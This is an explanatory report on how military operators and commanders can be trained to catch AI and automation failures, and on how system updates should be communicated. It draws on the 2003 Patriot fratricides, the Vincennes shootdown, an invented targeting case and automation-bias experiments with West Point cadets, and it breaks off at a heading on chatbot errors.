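# Training military operators and commanders for AI failures, and telling them when the system changes

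## What can fail when people and AI work as one system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find and rank possible targets, plan missions, and steer drones and uncrewed boats. Much of this software consists of decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, notes that militaries often use such systems to identify people and objects, match weapons to targets, and estimate the harm a strike may do to civilians. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the US Defense Department's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover these systems.

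Operators, such as missile crew members, image analysts and drone boat controllers, work directly with the AI system. Commanders decide on the use of force and answer for it, often based on output that several other people have already handled. Both must notice when the people and the machine together are going wrong, and know what to do next. Training can give them part of that ability, but some of it lapses each time somebody changes the system.

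### Failures in the parts and failures between them

Some failures occur within one part of the system. A model error is a wrong output from sound input, such as when a classifier receives a clear picture of a tractor and labels it "tank". A data error is a fault in the input itself. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, gives the example of early US strikes in the Iraq War, when satellite coordinates for targets were often accurate only to within 100 metres. An operator's slip is a simple human mistake, such as entering the wrong number of targets into a program that assigns weapons to them.

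An integration failure arises from the interaction of software, data, people and procedures, and it can happen even when every part works as specified. Thomas (2016) illustrates this with the battery fires on the Boeing 787 airliner. When a power unit detected low battery voltage, it shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, so the crew could not clear smoke from the cabin. The software had met all its requirements, but they were unsafe.

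Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, made a related distinction after reviewing more than 200 cases from a public database of AI incidents. Hoffmann uses "integration harm" to mean unintended harm from deploying a system in a particular setting. Integration failure is a broader term because it also covers many cases that Hoffmann classifies as failures of human oversight, where person and machine jointly miss something. The categories overlap in practice, as Hoffmann concedes, but they are still worth separating because they need different remedies. Better testing, for example, reduces model errors but does little to help a tired analyst with a misleading screen.

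Real cases can be hard to classify. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Personnel had failed to load a list of protected sites into the aircraft's guidance system, and the ICRC study lists that omission as one reason the hospital was mistaken for a Taliban compound. The omission appears to have been a slip. It was also an integration failure if the aircraft gave the crew no sign that the list was missing. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened, because the US military blacked out further details of the system in the public version of its investigation.

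### One recommendation, from sensor to commander

An invented case shows how the pieces combine. A drone films a walled yard at dusk. A truck is parked in the yard with a long steel mast folded over its cab. The truck belongs to a charity that drills wells.

At first, software works without human involvement, joining the video to a phone record that shows a handset of interest connected to a tower within a kilometre of the yard. Each source has its own inaccuracies, and combining them can increase the total uncertainty. The link between the phone and the truck is also an assumption, since nobody has measured it. Such assumptions have gone badly wrong. According to the ICRC study, a US data-analysis system called SKYNET used location and phone use to give a well-known journalist a higher probability of belonging to al-Qaeda than it gave many actual members.

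Next the model compares the truck with the launchers in its training images and returns "rocket launcher, 0.84". The score reflects how closely the truck resembles earlier examples, not the probability that it is a launcher in this yard on this evening. The developers took most of their training images at noon and from overhead, and included no drilling rigs. Small differences in how sensors collect data can cause errors. The ICRC study cites a 2021 press report on a US Air Force targeting model with a supposed success rate of 90% and a real one nearer 25%. In testing, nine out of ten detections by the model used in the yard were correct, which met the contract's requirement, but this detection is wrong.

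The operator sees a still image with a box around the truck, the label, the score and a pin on a map. She cannot see what the model learned from, or that in two of the five preceding frames it returned "crane truck". Nor does she know that last Thursday somebody lowered the threshold for showing a detection from 0.90 to 0.80. For months, whatever reached her screen had scored above 0.90 and had nearly always been a launcher. She looks at the mast, finds it plausible and marks the detection as confirmed. (People make this mistake without any model. In December 2008 decision makers approved an airstrike on civilians in Gaza after taking the oxygen tanks they carried for rockets.)

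What reaches the staff officer is a line of text: launcher, analyst confirmed, with a grid reference. The score has gone, and so has the blur. He counts the model's label, the phone record and the confirmation as three sources, although the confirmation was a glance at the very image that the model had classified. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law, *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*

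 traces some civilian casualties to decision makers who misunderstood the intelligence or how certain it was. A blurry image, the article suggests, could prompt a request for electronic intelligence on the same coordinates. Nobody makes that request here, because nothing in the line of text reveals that the image was blurry. The officer then runs the software that estimates civilian harm, which takes "launcher" as given.

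The lawyer sees the target category, a low estimate of civilian harm and a green mark beside "no-strike list", and on those facts the strike is lawful. She does not see that the software copies the list every Sunday, or that the charity's yard was added to it on Monday.

The commander receives one recommendation to approve or reject. The ICRC study warns that merging steps in this way replaces a series of human judgments with a single one, in which the last person in the chain decides whether to rely on the system. The commander cannot tell which checks a person made and which the software made, or that most of them depend on one poor image.

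Nobody in this chain broke a rule. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes looking for such failures at the handovers between person and machine, then tracing each one to its causes and effects, since a later step can reduce an error or amplify it. In the yard, the error grew most at the handover from operator to staff, where 0.84 became "confirmed". A provenance label would have helped. This is a mark on a document or target record that shows where its content came from, including whether AI produced it.

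### Trust, and why rare failures are hard to catch

The operator's mistake came from her mental model, her working idea of what the system does and when it is right or wrong. She assumed that anything on her screen was a launcher, and until Thursday that had worked. Chapa (2021), in *Trust and Tech*, compares AI operators with pilots whose pitot tube, the outside sensor that feeds the airspeed indicator, is blocked. The indicator may stay fixed when the aircraft's speed changes, yet move when its altitude changes. A pilot who knows how the sensor works can recognise this as a fault, while one who doesn't may miss it, or notice it and respond wrongly.

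Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish users who never consult the contrary evidence from those who know of it and defer to the machine anyway. Drills in cross-checking may help the first group, but the second needs reasons, and permission, to act on the evidence it already has.

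The same paper limits what counts as automation bias. Analysts using Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of potential targets, reportedly approved some of its output within seconds. If they had no time to verify anything, according to the paper, the resulting deaths should be attributed to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. That seems right, and it means that an armed force cannot use training to solve the problem of a workload it has itself imposed.

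Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's output even where it is more reliable than one's own judgment, often after seeing the machine fail. The same flaw can lead different people to either error. In an invented air traffic example from Larwood and colleagues, a controller who cannot understand the recommended landing order may start ignoring the system, or may accept its recommendations without understanding them. Calibrated trust lies between the two errors and means relying on the system only as much as its reliability in the case at hand justifies. For example, the system's output for an image taken at dusk may deserve less trust than its output for one taken at noon, even if both have the same score.

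A long run of correct recommendations makes such trust harder to keep. If a much better system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator reviews 20 a day, she encounters an error about once every 50 working days. Checking every recommendation takes effort and almost never finds an error, and she gets little practice recognizing failures. If nobody tells her afterwards that a recommendation was wrong, she counts it as another success.

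Several findings fit this account. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) reports that drivers pay much less attention once an autopilot is on. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, said after testing the company's Autopilot that he had driven past exits while absorbed in emails or calls. Experience does not guarantee protection. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. None of these findings isolates the rarity of failure as the cause, so that link is a plausible inference. If it is correct, training has to include the failures that operators rarely see in daily service.

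### What operators and commanders need to know

An operator needs to know the conditions in which the system fails, which a figure such as "90% accurate" does not describe. Larwood and colleagues suggest asking instead whether performance declines gradually or suddenly near the edge of what the designers planned for, and whether the errors follow a pattern. She also needs to know the signs of failure she can see from her seat, such as a label that flickers between frames or a score that jumps after a slight change of angle.

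The operator also needs a fallback, either another sensor or a manual procedure, and she needs to have practised it under pressure. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) cites research finding that people defer to machines more as a situation becomes more stressful, hurried and demanding. If the plan is for the machine to hand back control at its limits, she therefore has to do the most when she is least able to. Finally, she needs a clear rule that lets her disregard an output or halt the process without first proving that the machine is wrong.

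A commander can know far less about the software and still has to know three things.

- How reliable is the system in this mission, against this enemy, in this terrain and season? A supplier's average does not answer that. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their units may use a system, and warns that some questions, such as what the enemy will do next, stay uncertain however good the software is.
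- What did a person check, and against what? A second look at the same image is weak support.
- What has changed since the last exercise? Without an answer, the commander is relying on a unit that trained with a different system.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats brittleness and opacity as design problems and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The yard example supports much of this. No training course could have shown the operator the frames her display left out, or told the lawyer the date of the copied list; a designer has to put those on the screen. But the threshold changed after the system entered service, and a short message would have been enough to tell the operator about it.

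### Updates, and news in two directions

An update is any change to the software, model, data, settings or permitted uses of a system already in service. Changes other than new software versions can disrupt users' habits just as much, though users tend to think of updates as new versions. The examples in the table are invented.

| What changes | Example | What a practised user may now misjudge |
|---|---|---|
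| Software | The map shows uncertain positions as exact pins | How far to trust a location |
| Model | A retrained classifier does better in snow and worse at dusk | Which images need a second look |
| Data | A list of protected sites gains 400 entries and loses 30 | Whether "clear" covers a given building |
| Settings | The display threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.80 | What it means that a detection appears at all |
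| Permitted uses | Headquarters allows a planning tool in live targeting | Whether its past reliability carries over |

Average accuracy can hide such changes. Suppose the old model classified 90 of 100 test images correctly and the new model classifies 91 correctly, but gets 6 of the original 90 wrong. Backward compatibility is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right, which here is 84 out of 90, or about 93%. A practised user has learned to rely on the system in cases like those six, and no longer should.

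A change notice tells users and commanders how an update alters a system's behaviour. Civilian practice shows how minimal such a notice can be. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 over its Autosteer function, it sent new controls and alerts over the air with a text summary that drivers could skip. Kahn and colleagues note that no training or certification came with the update. Boeing's 737 MAX is a more serious example, although its flight-control software was not AI. According to Christianson and colleagues, Boeing wrote the software to make a changed aircraft handle like the older 737, so that it could sell the plane as an update and avoid the pilot training that a new airframe would require. Faulty sensor input then led the software to force two aircraft into repeated dives, and both crashed. Systems that keep learning during use pose a further difficulty because they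 may have no release date to prompt a notice.

Fault reports travel the other way, with users telling commanders, testers or developers that the system has failed or nearly failed. CSET recommends that units appoint a responsible-AI officer to handle both flows, passing new information to the unit and reporting incidents to higher authority. The reports need to reach commanders as well as developers because commanders can often act sooner. If the operator in the invented case had noticed the label flicker to "crane truck" and reported it, her commander could have issued an order that same evening requiring a second source for every detection at dusk. The developers would have needed to collect new images of drilling rigs, retrain the model and issue another change notice.

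## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

An order like that depends on somebody telling others about the fault. Before the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, tests of the US Army's Patriot air defence system had shown that its software sometimes mistook one kind of flying object for another, but crews went to war believing that it did not make this mistake. In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In another incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

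The public evidence on the Tornado is good, but there is less on the rest. Britain published a summary of its board of inquiry in 2004. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, released a few pages on Patriot's performance and kept the full report secret. The US Army's inquiry reports are also secret, and much of what outsiders know of them comes from passages quoted by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns. Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned colleagues about its automatic mode in 1992, so he is very well informed but is also arguing for a position.

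### Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station. In 2003 the station was a van where two people handled engagements. Software classifies each object on the radar, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals and so threatens the battery itself. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it gives permission to fire. In March 2003 batteries could also fire in self-defence without that permission.

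*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, in crowded airspace where a wrong classification was much more likely, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, it instructed units not to use the automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic. Afterwards there were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but nobody had died, and in Hawley's view the Army was far too pleased with the system. It then cut the training of operators and crews and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

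The Patriot's automatic mode was poorly suited to the airspace over Iraq in 2003. According to the Defense Science Board, the coalition deployed about 60 Patriot fire units, up to 40 of them American. In 30 days they engaged nine ballistic missiles, with eight clear successes and one probable success. Over the same period coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the software had wrongly classed just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, crews would have faced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. Several batteries could observe the same aircraft, so there were more chances for error than sorties, and the board put the number in the millions.

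### The Tornado

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles picked up the aircraft on radar.

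The software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its track met the programmed criteria. Those criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available around the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no answer. The lack of a reply seemed to confirm the classification, though it was already one of the software's criteria for a hostile missile. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

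Several other sources might have corrected the label.

| Possible check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1), which all coalition aircraft used | Nobody had loaded the codes at the battery |
| The wider air picture at battalion headquarters | The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the US, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
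| The aircraft's later flight path | The software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the crew fired first |
| The route home | The published return procedures did not take account of where the batteries were |

The table probably overstates the value of the Mode 1 codes. The British board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF signal at any point in the mission. If the power failure disabled both modes, loading the codes would have made no difference. The board still judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

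The Tornado's crew had procedures for flying home without IFF, but could use them only if they knew it had failed. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no fault. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a live IFF check of every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail.

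Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had. The British board gives one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting systems to soldiers, gives less than 10 seconds. The board's figure is better supported, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from US witnesses, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The two figures may also be measured from different moments. The difference matters for training because a practised crew can question a track or call the neighbouring battery in a minute, but can do little more than follow habit in a few seconds.

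*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)*, a US military news story, reports that US Central Command found the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed, but criticised the rules. It also noted that the crew had completed their training, but that the training focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. US batteries made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Tornado was the only target they shot down in the belief that it was an anti-radiation missile.

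Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss, though other systems might have prevented it. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the British findings. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification, and according to the British account, the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues likewise report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot.

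### The F/A-18 and the attack on a Patriot battery

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before any missile was fired. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This mid-war change altered the effect of a familiar order.

On 2 April, two Patriots brought down the F/A-18C of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). According to Hawley (2017), the incident began with a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," wanting the batteries to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know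 or had forgotten under pressure, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board and Hawley's earlier papers describe this incident as an aircraft misclassified as a ballistic missile. If the 2017 account is right, the initial error did not involve the aircraft, and practice in telling aircraft from missiles would not have helped. The battalion needed to know which mode its batteries were in and what the word "ready" would trigger. It also needed an order that meant "prepare, but do not fire". Once the false track had appeared, this was largely an integration failure, because the launchers and software did what their settings required and the director gave a sensible instruction.

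An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley argues that this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. That defence seems stronger for the crews than for the director, who had to understand the consequences of the mode the batteries were in when giving them orders. A reprimand also does little to correct the fault, since the next director would inherit the same settings and wording.

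The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from the war, though luckily there were no more missiles to shoot down.

In the third incident, according to the Defense Science Board, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they took for an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that the aircraft was a fighter, and that it bombed a radar after the battery mistakenly tracked it. The board's public summary does not identify the type of aircraft. If the news account is right, the battery's mistake gave the pilot reason to think it was hostile.

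### What tests had shown before the war

Two of the weaknesses behind these losses were already known. Mode 4 IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley's 2007 paper says that a series of operational tests had also shown that Patriot's automated logic misclassified tracks. Later software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and information about it was not added to operator training, tactics or the units' standing procedures.

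Hawley leaves open whether users were never told about the errors found in testing or were told to little effect. Either way, they kept believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. He gives no error rates or dates for the tests, so we cannot say how often a crew should have expected a false label. But even without a rate, a warning that such errors happened, with an example of how one looked on the screen, would have contradicted what crews had learned.

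Test findings got lost partly because of an untested assumption that operators would make up for the software's classification errors. When tests did reveal problems with human performance, developers and evaluators tended to call them isolated training issues that schools and units would deal with later, but most were never addressed.

Hawley found another reason when he took part in a test of new Patriot software after the war. For a hardware or software defect, the Army required the programme manager to write a "get well" plan before release, and an independent evaluator tracked its progress. If a fault was classed as a training problem, the evaluator could inform the commands responsible but could not demand a plan, and they did not have to respond. An armed force could fix this without new technology by requiring training commands to respond to test findings as programme managers do.

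Hawley also criticizes his own profession. When his team reviewed some 20 years of human-factors assessments of Patriot, it found no discussion of the operators' weakening control or their need for greater expertise. Hawley had raised the dangers of automatic operation in a 1992 working paper. He recalls a technical specialist from the Army inquiry telling him years later that the paper had predicted everything that happened. No version of it was published until 2005, so readers mostly have to take the two men's word for how specific the prediction was. The Defense Science Board's remarks on IFF independently support the broader charge that the Army had warnings and did little with them.

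### Drills and expertise

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked the laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried that operators were not taking in what their displays showed and that they trusted the automation absolutely.

Hawley first pointed to the training. Units practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating a fixed procedure until they could perform it correctly. A crew that passed the drill entered the operational rotation. The Army's inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Drills are useful for routine tasks such as loading a launcher, but they fail when the picture on the screen is wrong, because the procedure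 starts from the assumption that the picture is correct. Hawley compares crews trained this way to the software they supervise, which is brittle, meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

He wants expertise instead, meaning the ability to think critically about a developing situation using deep knowledge of the system and of tactics. Operators should know how the software reaches a classification and learn by experience when to trust it. This takes deliberate practice, which combines hard cases, feedback and coaching from people who are already good at the job. The Defense Science Board similarly asked for confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". An exercise based on the Tornado case might have a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder descend towards the battery while the link to headquarters is down. The crew would have to work out for themselves that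 the missile symbol could be wrong.

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley cites research suggesting that it takes several years of full-time work to reach even journeyman level in this kind of skill, meaning competent but not yet expert. Patriot units rarely keep people in the relevant jobs that long. Wars and ordinary moves account for some of the turnover, but he attributes a considerable part to the Army's personnel system. Better courses cannot make up for this if graduates leave the control station before they have learned the job.

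Hawley's team and the air defence school tried the approach in a demonstration with members of an operational Patriot unit, using training equipment, prototype lessons and expert instructors they had brought together. The article reports that the training performed well and that participants responded well to it, but it gives no scores and mentions no comparison group, so it is modest evidence that the method works better than drills. Units later became able to acquire the stand-alone training equipment, but the Army did little to follow up on the change in teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

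Hawley asks for much better training, yet by 2017 he writes that people are very poor at supervising highly automated systems and that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for that job. He thinks simulators help less than their advocates hope, because the extreme situations in which people must intervene are the hardest to train for. The two claims are compatible if expertise is necessary but not enough. An untrained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control, but even an excellent crew will miss things after hours in which nothing happens. He therefore also asks for displays and controls that let people influence an engagement before its last seconds, and for testing early enough to change the design.

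### What the Army changed

Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. It added oversight to engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors began teaching operators to query the system and look for evidence for or against its classification. Engineers also added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before an engagement. Crews had been putting launchers on standby to get a second look, and Weapon Safe lets them do so without relying on that workaround.

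Even this simple fix gave crews more to learn, because each design change altered how they used the system. Hawley's team was mildly surprised by how closely design and training were linked.

The improvement was partial, and Hawley's later writing is more pessimistic than his first. A 2006 test of software meant to correct problems from the war also tried out a new coordination centre intended to give the battalion a fuller picture. The test unit completed its training events but did not meet the performance objectives. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the training standard prepared them for, but the request to release it largely left out the human problems. In 2011 Hawley quoted the Pentagon's director of operational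 testing making nearly the same point about the most recent Patriot test.

Hawley reported in 2017 that the courses had new material but were not much longer, and that operators still moved on too soon. Incidents like those of 2003 continued to occur in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. He does not say how many there were, and they were test incidents, not combat losses. The Air Force still had to approve every Patriot shot, which protected friendly aircraft but would not make crews better at recognising false tracks. Hawley's assessment is almost ten years old, and the situation may have improved since.

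### The Navy's Aegis system and the USS Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job at sea. Kahn and colleagues find that Patriot and Aegis offer much the same choices, from manual identification to automatic firing with a human veto. The Army and Navy use them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can identify it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human.

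The Navy's approach did not prevent a far deadlier mistake in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, its crew had been warned of a possible attack, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the USS Stark, the year before. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They present this as harm from a bias against automation, but that label is doubtful because, on their own account, the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing, let alone reject it.

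The Navy afterwards sponsored a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which studied how ships' combat teams make decisions under pressure and how to support and train them. Kahn and colleagues do not draw on it. Their evidence about Navy training comes largely from a 1991 manual, which warns sailors that IFF may malfunction and tells them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. The manual cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988, and some of its caution may be a response to the shootdown. Despite this caution, the manual says that if time is short and no correct IFF reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", and a crew following that rule could have shot down the Tornado.

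The comparison also covers only a handful of accidents and leaves out how many tracks each system handled and how often crews avoided a mistake, so it cannot show which approach is safer. The settings differed too. A Patriot battery cut off from its headquarters has fewer people to consult than a ship's combat team, and a ballistic missile leaves less time than an approaching aircraft usually does. The comparison does support two narrower conclusions: services can run similar automation under very different rules and staffing, and keeping people in control does not ensure that they read the display correctly.

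*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation, attributing both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns to flawed acquisition and software development. It gives the USS John McCain's 2017 collision with an oil tanker as another example. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, and the Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering sailors who were proficient on older equipment. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Navy consistently puts the human first. The collision better fits Hawley's account of Patriot, in which the crew's errors began with decisions that developers, testers and trainers had made years earlier.

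In these cases, Patriot and Aegis sorted tracks by rules that people had written, not by machine learning. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) applies the Tornado case to newer systems, where the cause of a similar misclassification could lie in the training data or the model's learned weights. The parallel holds for the crew, who in either case see a confident label and have little time. It is weaker for investigators and trainers. The British board could compare Patriot's criteria with the known Iraqi threat and conclude that they were too broad, and an instructor could have explained to a crew which flight paths would meet those criteria. A learned classifier usually has no written criteria, so crews would depend even more on being told what it got wrong in tests.

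## Experiments on training people to catch a machine's errors

Hawley wanted Patriot crews to learn judgment instead of drills, but his team's trial with a working unit had no comparison group. Controlled experiments include one. They give people a problem and advice that is sometimes wrong, then count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Both counts are necessary because someone who rejects everything catches every error but also loses all the good advice. Training is worth having if it makes people reject more wrong advice without making them reject more correct advice.

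### West Point cadets and young civilians

Few researchers have tested soldiers for automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. The cadets took part in May 2025 and the civilians in 2022. The researchers kept only civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university, to make the groups alike.

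The civilian data came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same exercise to 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the US, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the UK. As Horowitz and Kahn expected, people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little background relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Few participants were in that last group, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Because the study did not follow anyone over time, it cannot show that a short course makes people overconfident, but the results are a reason to check.

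In the exercise, participants saw an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary, judging by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. After the participant's first answer, a supposed teammate usually offered a recommendation, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. Participants read on the screen that the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it was either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

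Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. By both measures, cadets made this error about half as often as civilians.

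Kahn and colleagues found that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as civilians did, in 44.4% of rounds compared with 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The number of rounds casts doubt on that conclusion. Each cadet played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of all rounds, so the whole group played about 520 easier rounds with AI advice. The comparison covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. The researchers counted anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer when the algorithm agreed would then count as averse to algorithms. If so, the 44% rejection rate largely reflects how often people did not need the advice, and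 the experiment does not show whether cadets ignore good advice more or less often than civilians do.

### Training, selection or the survey

West Point's teaching may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but the comparison can't establish this, because the cadets were not randomly assigned to the academy and did not do the exercise before they arrived. The academy introduces every cadet to AI, and the cadets scored higher than the civilians on an index of AI background (0.41 against 0.25). They were also warier of AI. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed.

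The practice scores suggest another explanation. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%, where guessing between the two possible answers would get about 50%. Many of the civilians seem to have been guessing, even with no time limit and a clear view of the aircraft, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the difference in skill.

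The setting differed too. The director of a compulsory course invited 529 cadets to take part for a small bonus towards their marks, and 236 accepted. A polling company surveyed the civilians. The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became common in that time. Kahn and colleagues think this matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. But if exposure to AI makes people better judges of its advice, as they suggest, three more years of exposure should have had some effect.

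Selection is an explanation that is harder to dismiss than any of these. West Point chooses its students, and the cadets differed from the civilians: 59% had a scientific or technical education, against 36% of the civilians, and 72% were men, against 43%. Sex did not predict errors in the adjusted analysis, and neither did knowledge of AI. The second result also counts against the training explanation, because if lessons about AI had protected the cadets, people who knew more about AI should have followed fewer wrong recommendations. General military training, care over the task, and the sort of person who gets into West Point all remain possible explanations. Kahn and colleagues say that they cannot prove training was the cause. A military academy could test this at low cost by giving the exercise to new cadets and again after their AI courses, or by teaching half of a year group one term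 earlier than the other half.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The young civilians barely distinguished the two (11.7% and 11.4%), although the full nine-country sample did. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust is well calibrated. Testing ought to matter, but in this experiment the label carried no information about accuracy, because the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice. People who heed what their armed force tells them about testing depend on that information being true, and a unit of such people would suffer most if it were out of date.

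### Wrong answers from a chatbot

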